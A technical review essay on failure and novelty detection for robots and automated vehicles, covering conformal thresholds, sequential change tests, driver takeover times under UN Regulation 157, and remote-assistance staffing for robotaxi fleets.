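*DriveOSS* (2026) is a dataset of 12,661 labelled frames for comparing lidar alone with lidar and camera together.

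### Does the car brake?

Nearly all of these results come from recorded images. In a closed-loop test, the score would control the car, and the car's response would change what the camera sees next. None of the works above reports such a test, and I found none elsewhere. Ramos and colleagues ran their detector on a self-driving car at 22 frames a second but give no results for braking or steering.

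The nearest closed-loop evidence comes from *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026), which examines vision-language-action driving models. These models reason about the scene before they plan a path, and they do not use pixel anomaly scores. In simulated scenes with a hazard, the planned path ran into the obstacle in 58.1% of cases at familiar sites and 65.0% at new ones. Each scene had a matching version without the obstacle, so the researchers could separate the effect of the hazard from that of the site.

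Those first tests evaluated a single plan, which the model might have corrected as it got closer. The researchers then placed a stationary vehicle in a simulation and let the model replan repeatedly as it approached, but it did even worse. Giving such a model a heatmap as an extra input might therefore change little, and a separate rule that commands the brakes directly would be easier to test.

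## Where should the threshold be set, and what is guaranteed?

Every rule for handing over control, including one that applies the brakes, needs a threshold. Lowering the threshold causes more false alarms and raising it causes more missed failures, so the best setting depends on how often the policy fails and how bad each kind of mistake is.

Suppose a share *p* of runs would fail without help. Write *B* for the loss that catching a failure avoids, and *C* for the cost of a needless interruption. If a lower threshold raises the detection rate by Δ*D* and the false alarm rate by Δ*F*, it is worth having when

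> *p* · Δ*D* · *B* > (1 − *p*) · Δ*F* · *C*

The table applies the published rates of FIPER, the gate by Römer and colleagues, to 10,000 runs, with an assumed failure rate of 2%, or 200 runs.

| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals | constant | 118 | 1,274 | 8.5% |
| Both signals | band | 144 | 1,568 | 8.4% |
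| Both signals | per-step | 182 | 3,430 | 5.0% |
| Either signal | constant | 186 | 5,586 | 3.2% |

The per-step threshold catches 91% of failures, but it also interrupts 35% of the runs that would have succeeded. Because successful runs outnumber failures by 49 to 1, only about one alarm in 20 is correct. For half of the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to under 2%.

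Moving from the band to the per-step threshold catches 38 more failures and adds 1,862 false alarms, or 49 for each extra failure. If a person needs 30 seconds to check an alarm, catching each extra failure takes about 25 minutes of checking. Requiring only one signal catches another four failures and adds 539 false alarms for each.

These figures are probably too pessimistic for a robot that fails only 2% of the time. Many of Römer and colleagues' test runs were in altered scenes, and a robot with so few failures would mostly work in familiar scenes, where false alarms should be rarer.

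*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) uses a similar cost rule to decide whether a robot that has already failed should attempt a repair, read more of its own sensors or ask a person. The threshold differs by type of failure because the robot diagnoses some types more accurately than others. Operators can measure that accuracy by staging failures before deployment, but they must repeat this whenever the model, the environment or the costs change.

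### Setting a threshold from successful runs

Engineers often have no recorded failures, so they cannot measure a detection rate. They can still limit false alarms by split conformal calibration:

1. Record *n* successful runs that played no part in training the score.
2. Note the highest score in each run.
3. Sort these peaks from lowest to highest.
4. Choose the largest acceptable false alarm rate, *α*, and use the *k*-th lowest peak as the threshold, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.

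The proof is by counting. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, its peak is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the combined ranking. The run causes a false alarm only if its peak lands in one of the *n* + 1 − *k* places above the threshold, and *k* is chosen so that the probability of this is at most *α*. The assumption that every order of the runs is equally likely is called exchangeability.

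Taking one peak per run matters because a long run has many chances for a false alarm. If each of 50 steps had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of successful runs would be interrupted. This is why the theorem does not cover FIPER's per-step threshold.

With 19 runs and a limit of 5%, *k* is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 peaks. With 18 runs, *k* would still be 19, but there are only 18 peaks to choose from. A limit of 1% requires at least 99 runs.

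With only the six successful runs in the invented example with the glasses, the guaranteed limit on the share of normal runs interrupted can't be lower than one in seven. At that limit, the threshold would be 0.70, the peak score in the run with the new tablecloth, and the gate would catch only two of the four failures. Ward and colleagues had seven calibration runs for their cable-plugging robot, so their limit couldn't be lower than one in eight, or 12.5%. Their best score interrupted 12% of normal runs.

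The "+ 1" in the formula is easy to leave out, which matters when there are few runs. With 20 runs, an ordinary 95th percentile is the second-largest peak, and a new successful run has a 2/21 (9.5%) chance of exceeding it, nearly twice the intended 5%. With the "+ 1", the formula picks the largest peak, and the chance falls to 4.8%. With 1,000 runs, the difference would hardly matter. Rolland and colleagues used the uncorrected percentile in their object-tracking monitor, so they describe its false alarm level as approximate.

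### Nineteen runs of a surgical robot

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, used this minimum of 19 runs per task. Their robot, the da Vinci Research Kit, is a research platform for robotic surgery. It picked up a needle and placed a ring over a post in simulation, and it pulled back artificial tissue and inserted a shunt in physical experiments.

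Their score comes from a world model that is trained only on successful demonstrations and predicts the camera image four steps ahead. The score is high when the actual image is improbable under that prediction, and they measure this improbability much as logpZO does.

With a camera on the robot's wrist, the gate caught 306 of 320 failures (95.6%) and raised false alarms in 2 of 80 successful runs (2.5%). With a fixed camera, it had no false alarms but caught only 46.2% of failures. The same 5% limit applied to both cameras.

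Both of the wrist camera's false alarms came in the ring task's 20 successful test runs, a rate of 10%. This does not contradict the theorem, because if the true rate were exactly 5%, two or more false alarms in 20 runs would still occur about a quarter of the time. When the researchers trained the model four times from different random starting points, the wrist camera averaged a 93.4% detection rate and a 4.7% false alarm rate.

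The researchers caused most of the failures themselves, for example by forcing the gripper open or drawing blood over the images, and the gate caught 98.7% of these 230 failures. It caught 87.8% of the 90 failures that the policy produced without interference. On replayed recordings, the alarm came on average 0.98 seconds after the failure began. The average delay was 0.07 seconds for blood over the lens and 3.4 seconds when the needle started in an unusual place.

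### Constant thresholds and bands

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) points out that a constant threshold does not account for how a score normally rises and falls during a run. If the score normally peaks while the robot grasps an object, the threshold has to be above that peak, so it misses smaller abnormal rises at other times.

A band follows the typical course instead. *Foresight* (2026) gives the formula

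> *τ(t)* = *μ(t)* + *q* · *σ(t)*

Here *μ(t)* is the average score of successful runs at time *t*, and *σ(t)* is the spread of those scores. To find *q*, engineers compute each calibration run's largest deviation above the average, in units of *σ*, and take a high quantile of these values. Suppose *q* is 3. If the score averages 0.6 with a spread of 0.1 during the grasp, the threshold is 0.9. If it averages 0.2 with a spread of 0.05 while the arm moves through open space, the threshold is 0.35, and a score of 0.5 sets off the alarm.

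Each run again contributes a single number, so the counting argument still works. The argument is exact only if *μ* and *σ* come from different runs than *q*, so Römer and colleagues describe splitting the calibration runs into two groups.

Using a band also requires matching each moment of a new run to a moment in earlier runs. Liu and colleagues tried matching by clock time, by relative progress through the run and by stage for their *ReAP* failure predictor. If a robot works more slowly than usual, matching by clock time compares it with later points in the earlier runs. Relative progress is hard to know before the run has ended.

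Huang and colleagues tested both kinds of threshold on the same runs. Each cell gives the detection rate, then the false alarm rate.

| Score | Constant | Band |
|---|---|---|
| World model, wrist camera | 95.6%, 2.5% | 87.5%, 0.0% |
| logpZO, wrist camera | 61.9%, 2.5% | 65.3%, 1.2% |
| Random network distillation, wrist camera | 42.2%, 2.5% | 42.5%, 5.0% |
| Entropy of planned actions | 29.4%, 0.0% | 10.0%, 17.5% |

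Neither type was better throughout. With a band, the entropy score fired more often in successful runs than in failed ones.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem limits false alarms in new successful runs from the same conditions, but not missed failures. A gate that flagged 5% of runs at random would satisfy a 5% limit yet catch only 5% of failures. As Agia explains, a limit on missed failures requires either recorded failures or assumptions about the unfamiliar conditions. Sinha and colleagues could limit missed faults in their taxiing test because their calibration data included runs with faults.

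*CURA* (2026) shows that a strict limit on false alarms can leave most failures undetected. Its alarms monitor AI agents that operate a computer, not robots. With the limit at 20%, the alarms caught 56% of failures in unseen tests. With the limit at 5%, false alarms fell to 1.9%, but the alarms caught only 24% of failures.

The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected, as Agia notes. A particular set can be unlucky. When the threshold is the largest of 19 peaks, the chance that the true false alarm rate exceeds *x* is

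> (1 − *x*)¹⁹

For *x* = 10%, this probability is 0.135, so about one calibration in seven produces a gate whose true rate is at least twice the intended 5%. With 199 runs, the true rate would usually lie between about 2% and 8%.

The limit on false alarms also isn't guaranteed for each kind of run. If engineers calibrate one threshold on ten equally common tasks, the overall false-alarm rate can be 5% even when nine tasks have no false alarms and the tenth has a rate of 50%.

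Combining signals also changes the limit on the false alarm rate. FIPER raises an alarm only when both of its signals exceed their thresholds, so its false alarm rate cannot be higher than that of either signal. ReAP raises an alarm when either of its two signals exceeds its threshold, so if each signal has a 5% limit, the combined rate can reach 10%.

### When conditions change

Engineers install a novelty gate for conditions unlike the training data, but exchangeability fails in those conditions. A robot can also leave its calibration conditions even when nothing looks new. Ward and colleagues list worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in operator behavior as examples.

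*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested what happens to a threshold when the scene changes. The researchers set each threshold for the π0.5 policy from 50 successful runs of the original LIBERO tasks, with a 5% limit, then used the thresholds unchanged in 6,000 runs with moved objects, altered surroundings, or recoloured and resized objects. They chose constant thresholds because such changes can alter the robot's speed.

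In one group of tasks with altered surroundings, the PCA-kmeans distance score ranked failures above successes very well, with an AUROC of 0.948. With an AUROC that high, some threshold would have given a balanced accuracy of at least 0.84. The transferred threshold was badly placed and gave only 0.68, either missing more than 60% of failures or interrupting more than 60% of successes.

The paper's own score, which compares the policy's plans with those of four noisy copies, did best on average, with an AUROC of 0.87 and a balanced accuracy of 0.76.

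FIPER missed its targets as well. Römer and colleagues set limits between 1% and 10% on the share of successful runs interrupted, but on average the constant threshold interrupted 13% and the band 16%. They attribute this mainly to the altered test scenes. They also used the same runs to train and calibrate the novelty score, which tends to make the calibration scores too low. Their two real tasks had only ten calibration runs each, too few to support any limit below 9%.

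Recalibrating with enough successful runs from the new conditions, as Xu and colleagues did, restores the guarantee for those conditions. Engineers can also try to anticipate changes by calibrating on deliberately altered scenes, as Rajaprakash and colleagues did, but the guarantee does not cover unanticipated changes.

### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Adaptive conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, corrects the threshold during operation. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) used it to predict collisions of simulated cars. The monitor predicts the car's next five positions and how close it will come to an obstacle. It raises an alarm if that distance is smaller than a safety margin, which depends on how wrong recent predictions were.

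After five steps, the monitor knows the true clearance. It sets *e* to 1 if the prediction was too optimistic by more than the margin and to 0 otherwise, then updates the error level that determines the margin:

> *δ*(new) = *δ*(old) + *γ* · (*δ*(target) − *e*)

With a target of 0.1 and *γ* = 0.005, every such error lowers *δ* by 0.0045, which widens the margin, and every adequate prediction raises it by 0.0005. The two balance when one prediction in ten is wrong. However conditions change, the share of errors over *T* steps is at most

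> 0.1 + 21/*T*

The guarantee allows an error rate of about 20% after 200 steps, the longest run in one of the tests, and 11% after 2,100 steps. It limits only the long-run average, so errors can cluster just after conditions change, when a car may be in most danger.

Each cell below gives the share of dangerous approaches that the monitor predicted, then the share of its alarms that were correct. The last column shows the results when the prediction model was also trained further on cases it had got badly wrong.

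| Change | Ordinary conformal | Adaptive | Adaptive, with further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five lidar beams missing | 56%, 85% | 56%, 92% | 94%, 76% |
| Strong lidar noise | 90%, 79% | 96%, 61% | 98%, 79% |
| Up to five other cars instead of one | 90%, 67% | 97%, 54% | 98%, 59% |

Adapting the margin caught more dangerous approaches in two of the three tests, but also caused more false alarms. In the third test, with missing lidar beams, it made no difference to detection, and only the further training helped.

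The method needs prompt feedback on whether it was right. A car can measure its clearance at every step, though Lin and colleagues assume exact knowledge of all positions. Feedback is harder to get for a gate that predicts whether a robot will finish a task. Once a person takes over, nobody can observe whether the policy would have failed, so there is no way to separate false alarms from correct ones.

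### Adding up evidence over time

A gate can also wait for several unusual images before it triggers. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, convert each novelty score into a p-value, the share of calibration scores that are at least as high. These p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in familiar conditions, but small values become more common in unfamiliar ones.

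A martingale test treats this as a series of bets against familiarity. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after every image. One simple version uses the factor

> 0.5 / √*p*

A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5, one of 0.25 leaves it unchanged and one of 1 halves it. In familiar conditions the factor averages 1, so the game is fair. By Ville's inequality, a stake that starts at 1 in a fair game has at most a chance *α* of ever reaching 1/*α*. Setting the alarm level at 20 therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. It takes two images with p-values of 0.01 to reach that level, or seven with p-values of 0.1. *CURA* used a test of this kind with a 10% limit and had false alarms in 9.7% of successful runs.

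The stake tends to shrink while everything is normal. After 100 familiar images it is typically around four billionths, and the gate then needs about 14 images, rather than two, with p-values of 0.01. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) proves that if the chance of ever raising a false alarm must stay below *α*, any detector's worst-case delay grows at least in proportion to ln(*t*/*α*), where *t* is roughly how long the detector has been running. With *α* at 5%, ln(*t*/*α*) rises from 9.9 after a thousand steps to 16.8 after a million.

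CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, avoids the slowdown by giving up the lifetime limit. It adds up evidence of novelty, subtracts a fixed allowance at each step and never lets the total fall below zero:

> *S*(new) = max(0, *S*(old) + evidence − allowance)

After a long quiet period, the total is therefore at zero and can rise immediately. The drawback is that false alarms will eventually happen, and engineers choose the average time between them. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) analyses this tradeoff for CUSUM tests built on conformal p-values.

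Video weakens both tests because consecutive images are nearly identical. One odd shadow that stays in view for 20 images is a single piece of evidence, but each test counts it 20 times. Cai and Koutsoukos reduce the problem by drawing several reconstructions of one image from a variational autoencoder and computing a p-value for each. In another version, they use only a short window of recent images. Neither remedy makes successive images independent, so they set the alarm level by experiment.

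One test of the CUSUM version used a simulated car that brakes for a stopped vehicle. A network trained only in light rain used camera images to estimate the distance to that vehicle. In 92 of 200 runs, the rain became heavier than in training, and the gate detected all 92. At an alarm level of 42, it raised false alarms in 2 of the other 108 runs and took an average of 17.9 images to react. Raising the level to 49 removed the false alarms but increased the average delay to 19.8 images.

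At 20 images a second, the higher level adds a tenth of a second of delay, during which a car at 95 km/h travels 2.5 m. The total delay is about one second, or 26 m, and the car started braking only about 100 m from the obstacle.

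## Can a driver take over in time?

The gate in Cai and Koutsoukos's simulation took about a second to react to heavy rain. If such an alarm goes to a human driver, the driver's response time adds to the delay. The delay matters most at Level 3, where drivers may look away from the road but must resume driving when the car issues a takeover request.

### From the alert to steady driving

A takeover usually goes through these steps:

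1. The system detects a reason to hand over control and starts an alert, such as a chime with a message on the screen.
2. The driver looks up at the road.
3. The driver puts down anything they are holding and moves their hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals.
4. The driver works out what is happening and chooses a response.
5. The driver steers or brakes.
6. The car settles into steady driving under manual control.

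Most researchers measure takeover time up to step 5. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, defines it as the time from the request to the driver's first conscious input. Experimenters generally record this input when the steering wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10%.

A driver's first input shows that they have started to act, but they may still drive poorly. In several experiments, drivers under time pressure responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Drivers who look up quickly may also still be slow to decide. In the simulator study *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers who were more aware of the traffic situation looked up sooner, but the time they took to make a conscious input depended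 mainly on their spare mental capacity.

The time budget is the time from the takeover request until the automation reaches its limit, for example at a blocked lane. It has to cover the takeover time plus a buffer for getting the car under steady control. From ten experiments, Liang and colleagues calculate that takeover took 2.65 seconds on average and that the experimenters' recommended budgets included an average buffer of 6 seconds. One research team tested buffers of three to six seconds and found that keeping collisions below its chosen threshold required at least four.

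### How long drivers take

The largest meta-analysis, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), covers 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45.

The longest time came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so those drivers had no reason to hurry. Across all the studies, the average takeover time was 3.95 seconds in low-urgency situations and 2.25 seconds in urgent ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers with time to spare first check their mirrors or adjust their seating position.

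They also compared conditions within the same studies:

| Condition | Compared with | Difference in average takeover time |
|---|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | no handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a film | no other task | +0.29 s |
| Eyes closed | alert, with no other task | +1.19 s |
| Surrounding traffic | no traffic | +0.49 s |
| Visual alert only | alert with sound | +1.41 s |
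| First takeover | second takeover | +1.00 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and visual alerts each come from five or fewer studies. Using a phone delays takeover largely because moving the arms back to the wheel can take longer than noticing and understanding the alert. Age had no consistent effect.

The effect of sleepiness is less certain because most studies did not record how drowsy their drivers were, and a participant with closed eyes in a simulator may be wide awake.

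Newer experiments give similar averages. In a 2024 experiment at 60 km/h, drivers took over in 2.07 seconds on average when they had three seconds to do so, and in 3.47 seconds when they had eleven.

Real drivers may often be slower than these averages. Many participants took over several times in one session, while a car owner might go months without a request. The averages also leave out participants who never responded. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, though, and people may react more slowly in a simulator because they are in no physical danger. Liang and colleagues found an average of 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, but those were probably test drivers already watching the road.

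The slowest drivers matter more for safety than the average. In one experiment, older drivers who were reading took 4.33 seconds on average to respond, with a standard deviation of 1.84, so six seconds was not unusual. Average times can't show how often far rarer delays occur, such as when a driver has fallen asleep. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes may come from these rare delays, perhaps one in 100,000.

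### A slow response at motorway speed

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) simulates a car that drives at 100 km/h and issues a takeover request seven seconds before it would reach a crash site. The car is then 194 m from the site. If the driver brakes at 6 m/s², the car needs 64 m to stop, so the driver must start braking within 4.7 seconds of the request.

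The table applies three response times from other experiments to this situation.

| Driver | Response | Distance covered | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average in the meta-analysis | 2.72 s | 76 m | 119 m |
| Average older driver who was reading | 4.33 s | 120 m | 74 m |
| Slowest in a test at 100 km/h | 6.7 s | 186 m | 8 m |

The first driver can stop comfortably, and the second stops with 10 m to spare. The third would hit the obstacle at about 93 km/h. The third driver's time comes from an experiment that gave drivers ten seconds to take over, where the median time was 3.5 seconds, so that driver might have reacted faster with only seven. But the calculation assumes full braking from the first moment, which a driver who has just looked up from a book may not manage.

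### What UN Regulation 157 requires

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which control a car's speed and steering on roads with a physical barrier between opposing traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. It has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) allows up to 130 km/h, but requires cars approved for more than 60 km/h to be able to change lanes by themselves during an automatic stop.

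The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand" and sets out what must follow:

1. The system keeps driving during the demand and may slow down. Films and games on the car's built-in screens stop immediately.
2. The alert becomes more insistent after four seconds at the latest.
3. If the driver does not take over, the car begins a stopping manoeuvre, no earlier than ten seconds after the start of the demand.
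4. The car switches on its hazard lights and aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s². It stops in the safest place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder or its own lane.

At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 m in those ten seconds and another 163 m while braking, or 524 m in total. For an event the car knows about in advance, such as the motorway exit on the driver's route, it must issue the demand early enough to stop before the exit even if the driver never responds. That means more than half a kilometre ahead, unless the car has already slowed down.

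Ten seconds is more than the average driver needs but a little short for the slowest driver in the table, whose 6.7 seconds plus a four-second buffer come to 10.7 seconds. To reduce the risk of a careless handover, the regulation requires the driver to have a hand on the wheel and the system to confirm that the driver is attentive, for example by checking that they are looking at the road. The attention check is not required if the driver is actively steering, braking or accelerating.

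The car also has to monitor whether the driver is available. It must demand that the driver take over if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. If it has not confirmed at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, in the last 30 seconds, it must warn the driver. If the warning goes unanswered for 15 seconds, it must demand a takeover. With the longest permitted intervals, the system could keep driving at 130 km/h for 55 seconds, or about 2 km, after the driver falls asleep before it begins to stop the car.

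### Which cars let the driver look away?

By late 2026, the two German carmakers that had sold Level 3 driving systems were withdrawing them. Mercedes received German approval for Drive Pilot in late 2021, the first for a production car, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶*, 2026). Mercedes no longer offers it on the new S-Class or the revised EQS. WardsAuto reports that in the United States the system worked only in California and Nevada, at up to 40 mph (64 km/h). BMW, citing weak demand, doesn't offer its system on the updated 7 Series (Padeanu, *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, 2026). Stellantis shelved its programme in 2025.

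These withdrawals are weak evidence about whether drivers respond in time. S&P Global (2026) concludes that the systems worked technically but were not commercially sustainable. Customers paid €6,000 to €7,000 for a system that worked only in good weather, on approved roads and, until recently, at speeds up to 60 km/h. The manufacturer is also liable while the system drives.

The carmakers are replacing them with more capable Level 2 systems, which leave the driver responsible. A newer UN rule, Regulation 171, allows hands-free motorway driving with such systems if the car constantly monitors the driver. In the United States, Mercedes plans to introduce hands-free driving at up to 85 mph on approved highways in spring 2027, according to DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*.

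China granted its first conditional Level 3 approvals in December 2025 and was working on a second batch in October 2026, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026). Volkswagen is testing there and aims to have its technology ready by 2027. TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026) reports that BYD has a permit for tests at up to that speed. China has also published its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026.

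### What sets off a request?

Regulation 157 requires a demand when the car is about to leave its permitted conditions, when a fault affects the system or when the driver becomes unavailable. It also lists "unplanned events", including roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry. In the documents it submits for approval, the manufacturer must declare the types of situation that trigger a demand.

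These rules don't require a novelty score. A manufacturer could use one to detect an unplanned event, or it could use a rain sensor, a map or a count of visible lane markings.

Published experiments suggest that many alarms from learned triggers would come too late for a driver who is looking away. Hecker and colleagues' failure predictor predicts failures at most two seconds ahead, which is less than the average takeover time. SelfOracle, the crash predictor by Stocco and colleagues, had to raise its alarm more than four seconds before the crash. If the alarm came with only four seconds left, an average driver would make a first input 1.3 seconds before the crash. In Cai and Koutsoukos's test, the car began braking about 100 m from the obstacle at 95 km/h. If it had instead asked an average driver to take over at that point, it would have been only 28 m from the obstacle when the driver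 responded, and it would have needed 58 m to stop at 6 m/s².

None of these experiments had a person waiting to take over, so they don't show how drivers would react to false alarms. At its stricter setting, SelfOracle would give a driver two or three false alarms an hour, even in normal conditions. Liang and colleagues warn that drivers may mistake a genuine request to take over for a false alarm if it comes very early, and may then ignore it.

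Learned triggers are more promising for gradual changes. Fog that thickens over several minutes could raise a novelty score long before the car reaches its limits, which would give the driver plenty of time to take over. For a sudden obstacle, the alarm would have to trigger the brakes directly.

### When no request comes

Regulation 157 requires the system to issue a transition demand to the driver "upon detection" of an unplanned event or a fault, so an undetected error produces no demand. For example, in fine weather and with all sensors working, a network might mistake a line of fresh tar for a lane marking and steer the car smoothly towards the verge.

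A supervising driver may notice a problem without a request from the car. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) reports that drivers initiate many interventions in Level 2 cars on real roads without being asked. At Level 3, a driver who is watching a film has no reason to look up unless the car alerts them.

The meta-analysis probably understates the delay when a car doesn't ask the driver to take over. Drivers took 0.58 seconds longer on average without a request than with one, but most studies without a request involved Level 2 driving, where participants were supposed to watch the road. Timing also started at an event they could see. Without a request, the delay has no upper limit if the driver isn't watching the road.

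Drivers who have come to trust an automated car may fail to take over in time even when they are watching the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track. After about 30 minutes, the vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and the automated car did not react. Of 76 drivers, 21 crashed into the object while looking at it, although they had been told about the system's limits and knew they were responsible for supervising it. Drivers who expect the car to alert them might be slower still, though this experiment did not test that.

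A novelty score could trigger a takeover request in some cases where the system would otherwise fail without warning the driver, but it would miss the tar if the network gives tar and lane paint similar embeddings.

### If the car can stop by itself

A quick response from the driver matters less if the car can stop itself. Under Regulation 157, if avoiding a collision would take braking of at least 5 m/s², the car itself must brake as hard as necessary, or swerve if appropriate. The slowest driver in the earlier example would then be in no immediate danger, if the car detected the obstacle. If the car demands that the driver take over because the lane markings have disappeared, and the driver ignores the demand, the car drives on for at least ten seconds and then stops.

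This works best when the system can still drive properly during those ten seconds, as it can when approaching a planned exit. If a novelty gate triggers the demand, however, the car is still being driven by a policy that may be unreliable in the unfamiliar scene. At 130 km/h, it would drive another 361 m in that time. Such a gate therefore needs a fallback controller that can take over at once, keep the car in its lane and slow it down while the driver gets ready. The regulation lets a car begin its stopping manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure, but it defines such failures as faults like a loss of power or braking, not an unfamiliar scene.

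The car may also have to stop in a motorway lane with fast traffic behind it. A driver who responds after 15 or 20 seconds can still prevent the stop, because taking over ends the manoeuvre.

Mercedes now plans to remove the need for a standby driver by going directly to Level 4. It expects production cars after 2030, according to its technology chief, as reported by 凤凰网.

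## How many remote assistants does a fleet need?

A driver at Level 3 is responsible for one car. A driverless car that needs human help sends a request to a support centre, where each remote assistant may cover dozens of vehicles. How quickly help comes depends on how many other vehicles need it at the same time.

### Advice or remote driving

In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers, brakes and accelerates over a wireless link. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) lists the difficulties: the network adds a delay, the driver cannot hear the surroundings, and speed and distance are hard to judge on a screen. At 30 mph, a car travels about 7 m during a half-second delay.

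In remote assistance, the automated system keeps driving while a person answers questions or suggests a path. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, reports in *Advice, not control* (2026) a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to staff in the United States and 250 milliseconds to staff abroad. Such delays matter less for advice than for steering because the car checks each suggestion against its own sensors before acting on it, though it may still follow a wrong answer.

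In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives an unusual road closure as an example of when the company's driverless lorries request help. Motional's reply describes a robotaxi that stops when it meets odd traffic controls at a pick-up point and sends staff a plan to approve. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. That share has dropped to about 6% because the cars have become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles.

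Waymo's cars send requests to remote staff when a situation is ambiguous, sometimes even when they could confidently proceed. Other requests are for staff to check whether the car is empty or clean, which is unrelated to unfamiliar roads. None of the companies explains how its software classifies a situation as ambiguous.

Some companies can drive their cars remotely in limited cases. Tesla said in its reply that staff may drive a car directly as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

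### Seventy people for 3,000 vehicles

As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 vehicles. About half worked in the United States and half in the Philippines. Keeping 70 assistants on duty day and night takes nearly 300 people working 40-hour weeks.

*Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) puts the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October. If the number of assistants had stayed the same, each would have covered about 60 vehicles, but Waymo may have hired more.

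The other six companies gave no staff numbers in their letters. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since loosened the rule, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*. The same article treats Waymo's ratio as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone. The ratio rules out constant remote driving, since nobody can drive 43 cars at once, but it gives little indication of how often the cars send requests for advice.

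### How long a request waits

Call centres estimate their staffing needs with queueing theory, and Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies the same method to automated vehicles. Write *λ* for the number of requests per hour and *s* for the average time, in hours, that a person spends on each. The average number of busy staff is then

> *A* = *λ* · *s*

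Goodall assumes that each vehicle requests help once per 397 hours of driving and that each request takes five minutes. If 3,000 vehicles are all driving, they send 3,000/397, or about 7.6, requests an hour. Each request takes a twelfth of an hour, so *A* is 7.6/12, or about 0.63.

One person could do all this work, but a car that asked while that person was busy would have to wait. The Erlang C formula gives the probability of waiting with *N* staff:

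> *P*(wait) = *X* / (1 + *A* + *A*²/2! + … + *A*ᴺ⁻¹/(*N* − 1)! + *X*), where *X* = (*A*ᴺ/*N*!) · *N*/(*N* − *A*)

For *A* = 0.63, it gives these results:

| Staff on duty | Requests that have to wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 2 | 15% |
| 3 | 2.8% |
| 4 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 0.05% |

Large teams need proportionately fewer spare people. To keep the chance that a request has to wait below 1%, a centre with an average of 0.63 staff busy needs four people, more than six times the average load. A centre with an average of 35 busy needs 51, about one and a half times the load. A company therefore needs fewer staff if one team serves many cities.

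Under Goodall's assumptions, covering all driving in the United States would take an estimated 19,072 remote operators working in shifts, with about 12 million vehicles on the road at any moment.

### Estimating the request rate

Under Goodall's assumptions, Waymo would have over 100 times as many assistants as the average load requires. The most likely reason is that its cars request advice far more often than once every 397 hours, the rate at which they disengaged their automated driving in California in 2018. Requesting advice does not disengage the automated driving, so that rate excludes these requests.

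*A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Hickert, Yan and Wu, 2024) reports that Cruise, a former competitor, averaged one remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles in San Francisco. At an assumed 15 mph, that is one every 10 to 20 minutes, over 1,000 times Goodall's rate.

Waymo's true rate could lie almost anywhere between these two. If its 70 assistants are busy half the time and all 3,000 vehicles are driving, each vehicle receives on average 42 seconds of help per hour. That could be one five-minute session every seven hours or one ten-second answer every 14 minutes.

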